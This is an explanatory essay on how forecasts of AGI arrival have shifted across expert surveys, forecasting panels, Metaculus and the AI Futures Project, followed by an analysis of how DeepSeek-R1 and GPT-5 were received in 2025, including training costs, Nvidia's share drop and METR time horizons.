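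The team turns each person's answers into a curve showing how the probability rises over time, then averages the curves. The table gives the year the average reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which respondents expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, although language models improved enormously in those years. It then moved 13 years earlier between two surveys, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. In 2016 the typical respondent expected AI to be able to write a passable high school essay by about 2026, but ChatGPT did so four years earlier.

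The choice of respondents matters too. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents to an earlier, much-quoted survey by Müller and Bostrom came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the most cited authors in AI. The AGI group was also the most likely to reply. AI Impacts reduced this problem by contacting everyone who had published at the conferences, but about four in five of those it contacted in 2016 did not answer.

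Respondents may not read definitions very closely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a 2019 survey, asked researchers when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They gave a 50% chance of this by 2060, almost the same date as the 2016 one for every task, even though the 90% milestone is easier. Many of them were probably answering a looser question about when AI would be roughly human-level.

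### Why two questions gave dates 69 years apart

The two dates from 2023, 2047 and 2116, are hard to reconcile. A job consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job that way too, so full automation should come no later than 2047. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because respondents to the question about occupations were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. They were also told to ignore the advantages of simply being human, as in serving on a jury.

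The order of the questions may explain part of the difference. Before giving a date for full automation, the 774 people who answered that question had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just been thinking about midwives or hostage negotiators will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task".

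Averaging can then turn a modest difference of opinion into a large difference in the reported date. Suppose 55% of respondents are sure that full automation will come by 2050, and 45% are sure it won't come before 2120. The average probability for 2050 is 55%, so the reported date, when the average reaches 50%, is no later than 2050. If a new wording makes one in ten of all respondents switch to the later date, the average for 2050 drops to 45% and the reported date moves to 2120 or later.

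The gap between the two dates was 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so one unusual sample doesn't explain it. A figure that depends this much on wording is no guide to whether to expect AGI in the 2040s or the 2050s. Changes in the answers to the same question are more informative, and both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry. It also surveys superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026, before most of that year's big results in mathematics.

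The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, but expected it in 2047.

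People can easily drop the "if" when they quote these dates. Combining the experts' median answers gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 by linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2065 points.

The difference between 2050 and the 2023 survey's 2047 also doesn't show that experts became more cautious, because the two forecasts use different definitions. The institute's definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, but harder because it requires a product on sale that beats the top 10% of professionals.

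A question the panel answered twice is a better guide to how opinion changed. In 2025 and 2026, panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the average rose in nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

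The wording of some of the panel's questions is also a problem, because panelists have to predict what the panel will eventually conclude. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, this led the institute to misreport an early result, which it later corrected. A panelist who is certain that AI will progress at a moderate pace, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% for rapid progress while giving it no chance. The AGI question also depends on the panel's verdict, so the 80% partly measures whether experts expect to agree with each other.

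### Metaculus and the model car

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and earn points for accuracy, has run two questions about AGI for years. The harder one is when someone will announce the first "general AI system". According to the Longterm Wiki, to qualify, a single system has to pass a very demanding Turing test, score at least 90% on average on a large set of academic questions, write correct programs at the first attempt 90% of the time, and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari.

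The median forecast for this question has been surprisingly stable. When GPT-4o was a current model, the median was the middle of 2030, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from December 2026 to March 2039. In October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of November 2030, with the middle half running from March 2028 to October 2036. Forecasters had become more confident about the date without changing it much. The date may have barely moved because the question requires an AI to assemble a model car. An AI that solves famous problems in mathematics will not count until it can also control a robot well enough to fit small plastic parts together.

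The easier question, about a "weakly general" system, doesn't require a robot. The system must pass a simpler Turing test, do school mathematics, solve language puzzles and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In early 2020 the Metaculus forecast was around 2051. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that it had moved about 25 years earlier, to January 2026. That month passed without a qualifying system. By June 2026 the median forecast was June 2028, and by October it was September 2027.

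The 2023 forecasters were therefore too early by their own question's criteria. But a question like this can also stay open because nobody has given one system all the required tests. Precise criteria prevent arguments about what AGI means, although the date the question resolves may then depend on when someone organizes a Turing test.

### The revisions of AI 2027's authors

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its best-known author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually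 all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The 2018 figure is a rough reconstruction from an answer Kokotajlo gave on Metaculus.

Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland had a median of 2027 when the scenario came out. They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, but that year can come well before the median. If 2027 has a 15% chance and every later year has less, the median could be well into the 2030s. Newspapers that in early 2026 reported a long delay had compared the old most likely year with a new median. The real change over those nine months was about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland.

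Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later raised this estimate to 75%. Their least accurate prediction was about public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey they had chosen to track it.

Progress in early 2026 then led these forecasters to shorten their timelines, which they had previously lengthened. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up.

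By August the authors had a simple way to calculate this date from how much AI already speeds up programmers. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the waiting time is

*T* = *d* × log₂[(*F* − 1) / (*U* − 1)],

where *U* is the present speedup, *F* is the speedup that an automated coder would give, and *d* is how long it takes for the speedup minus one to double. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present speedup of 2, a final speedup of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The result is 21 months, or May 2028. (A fuller model and other evidence gave him November 2027.)

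People who agreed about future progress could still get dates 20 months apart from the formula if they disagreed about how much AI was already speeding up work. Anthropic's staff had put their average speedup at 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, had measured a speedup of at most 1.2, which would delay the date until May 2029. METR thought its figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part.

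In November 2026, after a three-month investigation inside Anthropic, METR published an estimate that the company was making progress in AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. They now expect an AI that can replace all of a company's human AI researchers in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

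The report is good evidence of acceleration but weaker evidence of how far it will go. METR relied on a private Anthropic measure of AI ability, and the published version leaves out the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites contrasting data from real work at OpenAI, where the length of the tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's benchmark would suggest. Both findings could be true, because they concern different companies and AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks even if it fails at long ones.

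### Mathematics and the disagreement between Patel and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a popular podcast on AI, shortened his forecast the same month. He had once told the Limitless Podcast that AGI had a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, and earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

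Both METR's report and the speed of progress in mathematics influenced him. In 2023, he recalls, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high school students, and in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours.

Patel had previously read too much into AI's mathematical ability. In the interview *Grant Sanderson*, he reminds Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, that in their first interview three years earlier he had asked whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold would simply be AGI. Sanderson had replied, correctly, that it would be another benchmark.

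His new argument depends on a resemblance between mathematics and AI research, rather than on treating a solved problem as a sign of general ability. AI has excelled where a computer can check the answer, and a company can check an idea for improving a model by trying it and measuring the result. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions, but thinks this matters less in AI research, because companies want recipes that work and don't need a new theory to explain them.

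The resemblance is imperfect because a program can check a proof with little computing power, while testing an idea about training may tie up thousands of chips for weeks, and an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. AI research may also be getting harder. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, which summarizes both sides, cites work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas suggesting that each step of progress takes more effort than the last. If so, doubling AI researchers' productivity would not double the pace of progress for long.

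Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Patel on this point. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off an explosion of progress within three years by improving its own software, with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but by the end of 2027 he expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest store for computer games, and control a robot that folds laundry at about human speed.

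The two men therefore agree on much of what AI will do next year and disagree about a feedback loop that nobody has yet observed in full. The predictions about games and laundry are easy to check, but if they came true, that would not show which man is right about the loop, because both expect rapid short-term progress.

### What the public expects

Ordinary Americans expect less from AI than people who work in the field, though they still expect a lot. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted at Anthropic, compared US adults with the company's staff. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026, and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered an internal poll, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*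 reports that 91% of the staff expect Nobel-level AI by 2030.

| Belief | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already carry out and publish a scientific study | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my job by 2030 | 5% of workers | More than 50% |

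The two groups agree about what AI can do now but disagree about the next few years. Knowledge of secret models doesn't seem to explain the difference, because it should have led Anthropic's staff to rate present AI higher too. The staff may have a better sense of how fast AI is improving, or they may have joined the company because they already expected rapid progress. They also have a financial interest in its success.

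Experience with AI seems to account for some of the difference. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expect it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who have never used it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. But people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to try it, so we can't tell from these figures how much using it changed their minds. Technical workers who use AI regularly expect it to be able to do 40% of their work by 2030, far below the 75% that Anthropic's staff expect for their own jobs.

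In September, a second Morning Consult survey of 7,613 adults found that 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% in August. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a five-point difference with samples this large. OpenAI's announcements of the "AGI era" and its Navier–Stokes proof early that month may have influenced people, but two surveys are too few to separate the effect of news from a longer trend. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which has no connection with Anthropic, the public's rating of AI's impact rose by only 0.07 points in nine months. That question is about society in 2040, so news may affect people's answers to it less than their answers about a scientific discovery.

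### Whether forecasters learn or follow the news

A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to move the date earlier next month already has a reason to do so now. Lifland failed this test between 2021 and April 2025, when all five revisions in the full list of his forecasts made the date earlier. He attributes one revision to having underestimated progress on two benchmarks. He no longer remembers the reason for another, but thinks it was partly the time he spent around people who expected AGI soon.

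In *Where I stand on RSI*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that the competitive culture around the San Francisco AI companies amplifies every worry about AI. He recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not occur when expected.

Moves to later dates can mislead in a different way. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, the median forecast stays the same number of years away, so its date moves one year later every year. Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away at the end of 2022 and about five years away in January 2026. Most of the change in his predicted date therefore came from the passage of time. He did learn something from his errors, because he and Lifland measured how far reality had fallen behind their scenario and used the result in later forecasts.

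The revisions of November 2026 look more like a reaction to news. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have made them months earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the same acceleration. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that, six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. But companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, and it was sensible to give more weight to outsiders who had seen the data. It is harder to defend giving the result less than a 4% chance when the companies' own statements pointed towards it.

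Forecasts with a clear outcome allow a stricter test. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, including Navier–Stokes, and a foundation offers $1 million for each. AI did so in roughly the first year. If the chance had been the same every year for 15 years, it would have been about 6% a year, and the experts probably expected most of it to fall in the later years.

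The panel also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a benchmark. In spring 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, were those that take a person an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed.

Together with the high school essays, these cases suggest that experts' predictions tend to be too late for specific feats that a computer or an examiner can check. Forecasts of broader change have more often been too early, as with Metaculus's weakly general AI and the pace of *AI 2027*. A surprising proof is therefore a stronger reason to expect more proofs soon than to bring forward the date when AI can do every job.

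Some predictions will soon face the same test. In 2025 Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into a testable claim, which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave about a 6% chance of coming true. But he also expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below the speedup METR found at Anthropic, so skeptics of company forecasts have not always been right.

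### What a planner can do with a forecast

Most planning decisions depend on whether AGI is likely enough to arrive within the life of the plan to justify the cost of preparing, and planners rarely need to know the exact year. If a measure costs *c* and would prevent a loss *L* if AGI arrived within that period, it is worth taking when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that AGI arrives within the period.

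Erdil's lowest estimate of the chance of an explosion of progress within three years is 10%, while Kokotajlo's estimate is 50%. To be worthwhile, a measure must prevent losses of more than ten times its cost if the explosion happens on Erdil's figure, or more than twice its cost on Kokotajlo's. A government could therefore adopt a measure that would save 20 times its cost, as an emergency plan for a cyberattack by advanced AI might, without deciding who is right. Their disagreement matters only for measures that would save between two and ten times their cost. Erdil and Kokotajlo similarly agreed in their debate that society needs a plan in either case.

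The most relevant milestone depends on the decision a forecast is meant to inform. Forecasts of when AI research will be automated are useful to an official worried about AI companies losing control of their systems, while someone choosing a career needs a forecast about jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is closer to a jobs forecast because it requires a product on sale at a tolerable price. Its experts' median answers imply about a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25) of reaching that milestone by 2039, when a person who starts work at 22 in 2026 will be 35.

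The planner also has to check what a forecast assumes. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has assumed in its dates that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown can use these dates to estimate what would happen without one. A company that wants to know when AI will transform its industry has to allow for the chance that governments or AI companies might slow development.

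Consulting one expert is not enough. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts, which a single expert's forecast can't show. Mowshowitz thinks AI might automate its own research in 2027, but he still advises against any plan that depends on it.

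## The reception of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 in 2025

Forecasts of AGI usually change over months or years, but two model releases in 2025 shifted many people's expectations within days. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, and investors began to doubt that AI would need as many chips as they had assumed. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, and many commentators concluded that AI had nearly stopped improving.

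### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, in late 2024, but kept the training method secret. DeepSeek published a working method and a model that anyone could download, modify and use commercially.

Developers had usually taught models to reason by giving them worked examples from people. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the company skipped this step for an experimental version called R1-Zero. It took an existing model, V3, and set it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer could check the answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A program gave each answer a reward *r*, mainly for being correct, and compared it with the other 15:

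*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training made answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and four of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has an *A* of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A correct answer has a higher *A* when it is rare, but if all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

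DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of reasoning to imitate, but during training its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers were also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, using some examples of readable reasoning.

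R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against the 79.2% that OpenAI had reported for o1. It did worse than o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and much worse on simple factual ones (30% against 47%). R1 was therefore not the best model in the world, but it surprised people because it seemed to have cost so little.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The famous cost figure of $5.576 million came from an earlier paper about V3, the model on which R1 was built. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) based it on 2.788 million chip-hours of training on Nvidia H800s, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek later put the additional training for R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000.

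The V3 report states that its cost figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries and treats the chips as rented. Buying the 2,048 chips in the company's cluster would have cost about $61 million at $30,000 each. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the cost table doesn't include the training of that model.

The number of hours DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run is plausible, although some people suspected that the company had understated even this run. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The usual formula for training compute is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters used per token and *D* is the number of training tokens. For V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, it gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported time, each chip had to perform about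 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, well within what an H800 can do. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes a similar calculation and predicts 2.5 million hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

DeepSeek did train V3 efficiently. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better than V3. But many people compared the $5.6 million cost of one training run with the tens of billions of dollars that American companies were spending on data centers, which could support many runs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, a competitor of DeepSeek who wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, offered a fairer comparison that month, between one training run and another. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 was roughly what he would have expected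 from the industry's falling costs.

### Why Nvidia lost $589 billion in a day

On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reports that the Nasdaq index fell 3.1% and that Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10%.

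Investors reasoned that if a company could train an excellent model with a tenth of the chips, Nvidia's customers might stop increasing their orders. Nvidia's share price depended on years of growth in those orders, so a small cut in expected growth could lower it a lot, even if investors didn't think the AI boom was over. In the simple price formula, with a required return of 8%, cutting the growth forecast from 6% to 5.6% lowers the justified price from 50 times next year's payment to about 42 times, a drop of 17%.

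The timing of Monday's fall in share prices is harder to explain, because DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier and R1 had been available for a week. Over the weekend, however, DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's US download chart. Most investors probably noticed the cost only after the app became famous, so the size of the fall reflected their sudden attention as well as what they learned.

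### The argument that cheaper AI needs more chips

Microsoft's Satya Nadella responded to the news by invoking the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power cheap enough for many new purposes. Nadella similarly expected the use of AI to rise as it became more efficient.

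Whether this happens depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. Suppose that an improvement cuts the computing needed for each answer to a fraction *c* of what it was, and that the price falls in proportion. If demand has a constant price elasticity *ε*, the number of answers people buy is multiplied by *c*^(−*ε*), and the total computing by

*c* × *c*^(−*ε*) = *c*^(1 − *ε*).

If costs fall to a tenth and the elasticity of demand, *ε*, is 0.5, people buy about three times as many answers, but producing them takes only a third as many chips as before. If *ε* is 1.5, they buy 32 times as many, and demand for chips triples. The Jevons paradox occurs only if *ε* is above 1. Nobody knew the elasticity for AI in January 2025, so investors had some reason to worry.

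There were two further reasons to expect demand for chips to hold up. Companies could use the savings from cheaper training to build better models rather than buy fewer chips, and R1 needed a lot of computing power in use because it wrote a long chain of reasoning before it answered. Nvidia made this second point when it praised R1 as an example of "test-time scaling", in which a model improves by computing for longer on each question. DeepSeek itself wanted more chips. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said that money had never been a problem for the company, but that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was.

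Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the day after the crash, and demand for chips kept growing. The company's revenue was $39 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the crash and $96 billion in a quarter 18 months later. The prediction that efficient models would reduce its sales was wrong, at least over that period.

This doesn't prove that the Jevons argument was right. To test it, an economist would need to know how many chips companies would have bought if DeepSeek's methods had never appeared. They might have bought just as many, because they were racing each other to train larger models or because investors kept supplying them with money. Cheaper AI was one of several reasons for the growth. Some of the spending in 2026 became part of a wider dispute about a bubble.

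### The launch of GPT-5

Sam Altman raised expectations for GPT-5 before OpenAI released it on August 7, 2025. In July he said on a podcast that he had felt useless when it answered a question he could not. The night before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*. He compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD in any subject. But he also told reporters that GPT-5 still lacked something important for AGI, because it did not keep learning after its release.

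GPT-5's launch went badly. In a chart in OpenAI's presentation, the bar for a score of 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%. The GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models with a router. This program sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasoned. The router broke for part of the first day, and Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem much dumber than it was.

OpenAI had also removed its older models from ChatGPT without warning, including GPT-4o, which most people had used since 2024. Some had built their work around it, while others saw it as a friend, and they found GPT-5 curt and cold. After a day of angry posts on Reddit, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

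These complaints were reasonable, but most were about the product and revealed little about how capable the underlying model was. Some users missed GPT-4o's warmth, which has little to do with GPT-5's ability to write software. Others had hard questions sent to the fast model, so they never saw what the slower one could do.

Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport raised the possibility that AI might not get much better. He argued that training ever larger models had stopped producing the leaps that led to GPT-4, and that newer techniques, such as training models to reason, improved them only on particular kinds of task. GPT-5 seemed to fit this argument because it came almost two and a half years after GPT-4 and many people considered it a modest improvement on the models they already had.

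### Where GPT-5 fell on METR's trend

The claim that progress had stalled can be checked against a measure that existed before GPT-5. In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR, where they worked, measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. It pays professionals to do a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, has a model attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

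*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, which the model usually finishes much faster. The model's chance of success varies among tasks of that length rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

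Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later revised its estimates after adding harder tasks, so most of these models have two figures:

| Model | Released | First estimate (minutes) | Revised estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 | 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 | – |
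| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 113 days after o3. The long-run trend predicted that the time horizon would rise from o3's 94 minutes to about 140 in that time, and METR measured 138. GPT-5 is also close to the trend in METR's revised figures, which imply faster growth since 2023, with time horizons doubling every 131 days. That trend predicts 220 minutes for GPT-5, and METR measured 214.

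METR's first estimate for GPT-5 is too uncertain to confirm such a close fit. Its 95% interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so the result for GPT-5 alone can't show whether progress was steady or had paused. The estimate was also below the even faster trend that METR calculated for models released since 2024, which predicted 193 minutes on the first set of estimates. But the measurements gave no sign of a stall. In a *Progress Report* for June to August 2025, METR thought that progress might recently have been faster than the long-term trend.

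The time horizon also helps to explain why GPT-5 felt like a small step. Its horizon was about 26 times GPT-4's on the first estimates. GPT-4's had been only about eight times GPT-3.5's, based on the figures in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. But OpenAI had already released much of the gain in o1 and o3, so people who had used those models saw an improvement of only about 50% in August. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the same model would probably have looked like a breakthrough.

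These ratios should be read with some caution. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that every doubling of human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount, and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of this easy range, so the factor of 26 overstates how much AI had improved since GPT-4. The step from o3 to GPT-5 was above the easy range, so this criticism doesn't make it look smaller.

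Many ChatGPT users never tried the long-reasoning model that METR had tested. According to Altman, fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a typical day before the launch, and only 7% did just after it. The rest mainly experienced GPT-5 as a fast chatbot with a different personality.

### The claim that 95% of companies got no return

Later that month, a report from an MIT Media Lab project seemed to confirm that AI was disappointing. MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) claimed that companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and that 95% of organizations were "getting zero return". Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), published in Fortune on August 18, brought the claim to a wide audience with a headline saying that 95% of companies' AI pilots were failing.

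The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. These methods are reasonable for learning why projects run into trouble, but they are a poor basis for a precise failure rate. If the 5% came from the interviews, it would mean two or three organizations. The researchers also relied on what people told them and did not examine company accounts.

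It is not even clear what the 95% is a percentage of. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail* (2025) quotes passages in which the report refers first to organizations and then to pilots, of which 5% were "extracting millions in value". The figures behind the claim describe a third group, in which 60% of organizations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put such a tool into regular use. On those numbers, a quarter of the organizations that tried a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% had never run one.

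"No measurable impact" on profit also doesn't mean no return. A company may be unable to measure the effect of a tool that saves each lawyer 20 minutes a day, especially within six months. The figure also covered only official projects. Fortune (2025), reporting on the same study, said workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, though only 40% of companies had bought subscriptions. Those workers presumably benefited from AI, even if the benefit never appeared in a company budget.

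The report attributed many of the failures to tools that did not remember feedback or adapt to a company's way of working. This is plausible and consistent with GPT-5's zero for memory storage in the AGI Score. But NANDA had an interest in the diagnosis, because it was developing infrastructure for AI agents that would supposedly fix the problem. The study is best read as evidence that companies found AI hard to adopt in early 2025, since it did not test whether models were improving.

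### Altman's remark about overexcited investors

Altman added to the pessimism a week after GPT-5's launch, when he told reporters at a dinner that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. He compared the mood to the dot-com bubble, when smart people became too excited about something that was partly true. He also called AI the most important development in a very long time and said he expected OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centers.

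These statements are consistent, as the railway mania of the 1840s showed. Altman was talking about prices, NANDA about adoption and GPT-5's critics about ability, but news reports combined all three into a story about AI falling short. On August 19 Nvidia fell 3.5% and the software company Palantir more than 9%, and journalists cited both Altman's remark and the 95% figure. Neither contained much new information about either company's earnings.

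### What later models showed

The next models did not support Newport's suggestion that AI might not get much better. In November 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of two hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it considered in line with the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 reached almost five hours the same month, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 in February 2026, though Lee notes that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

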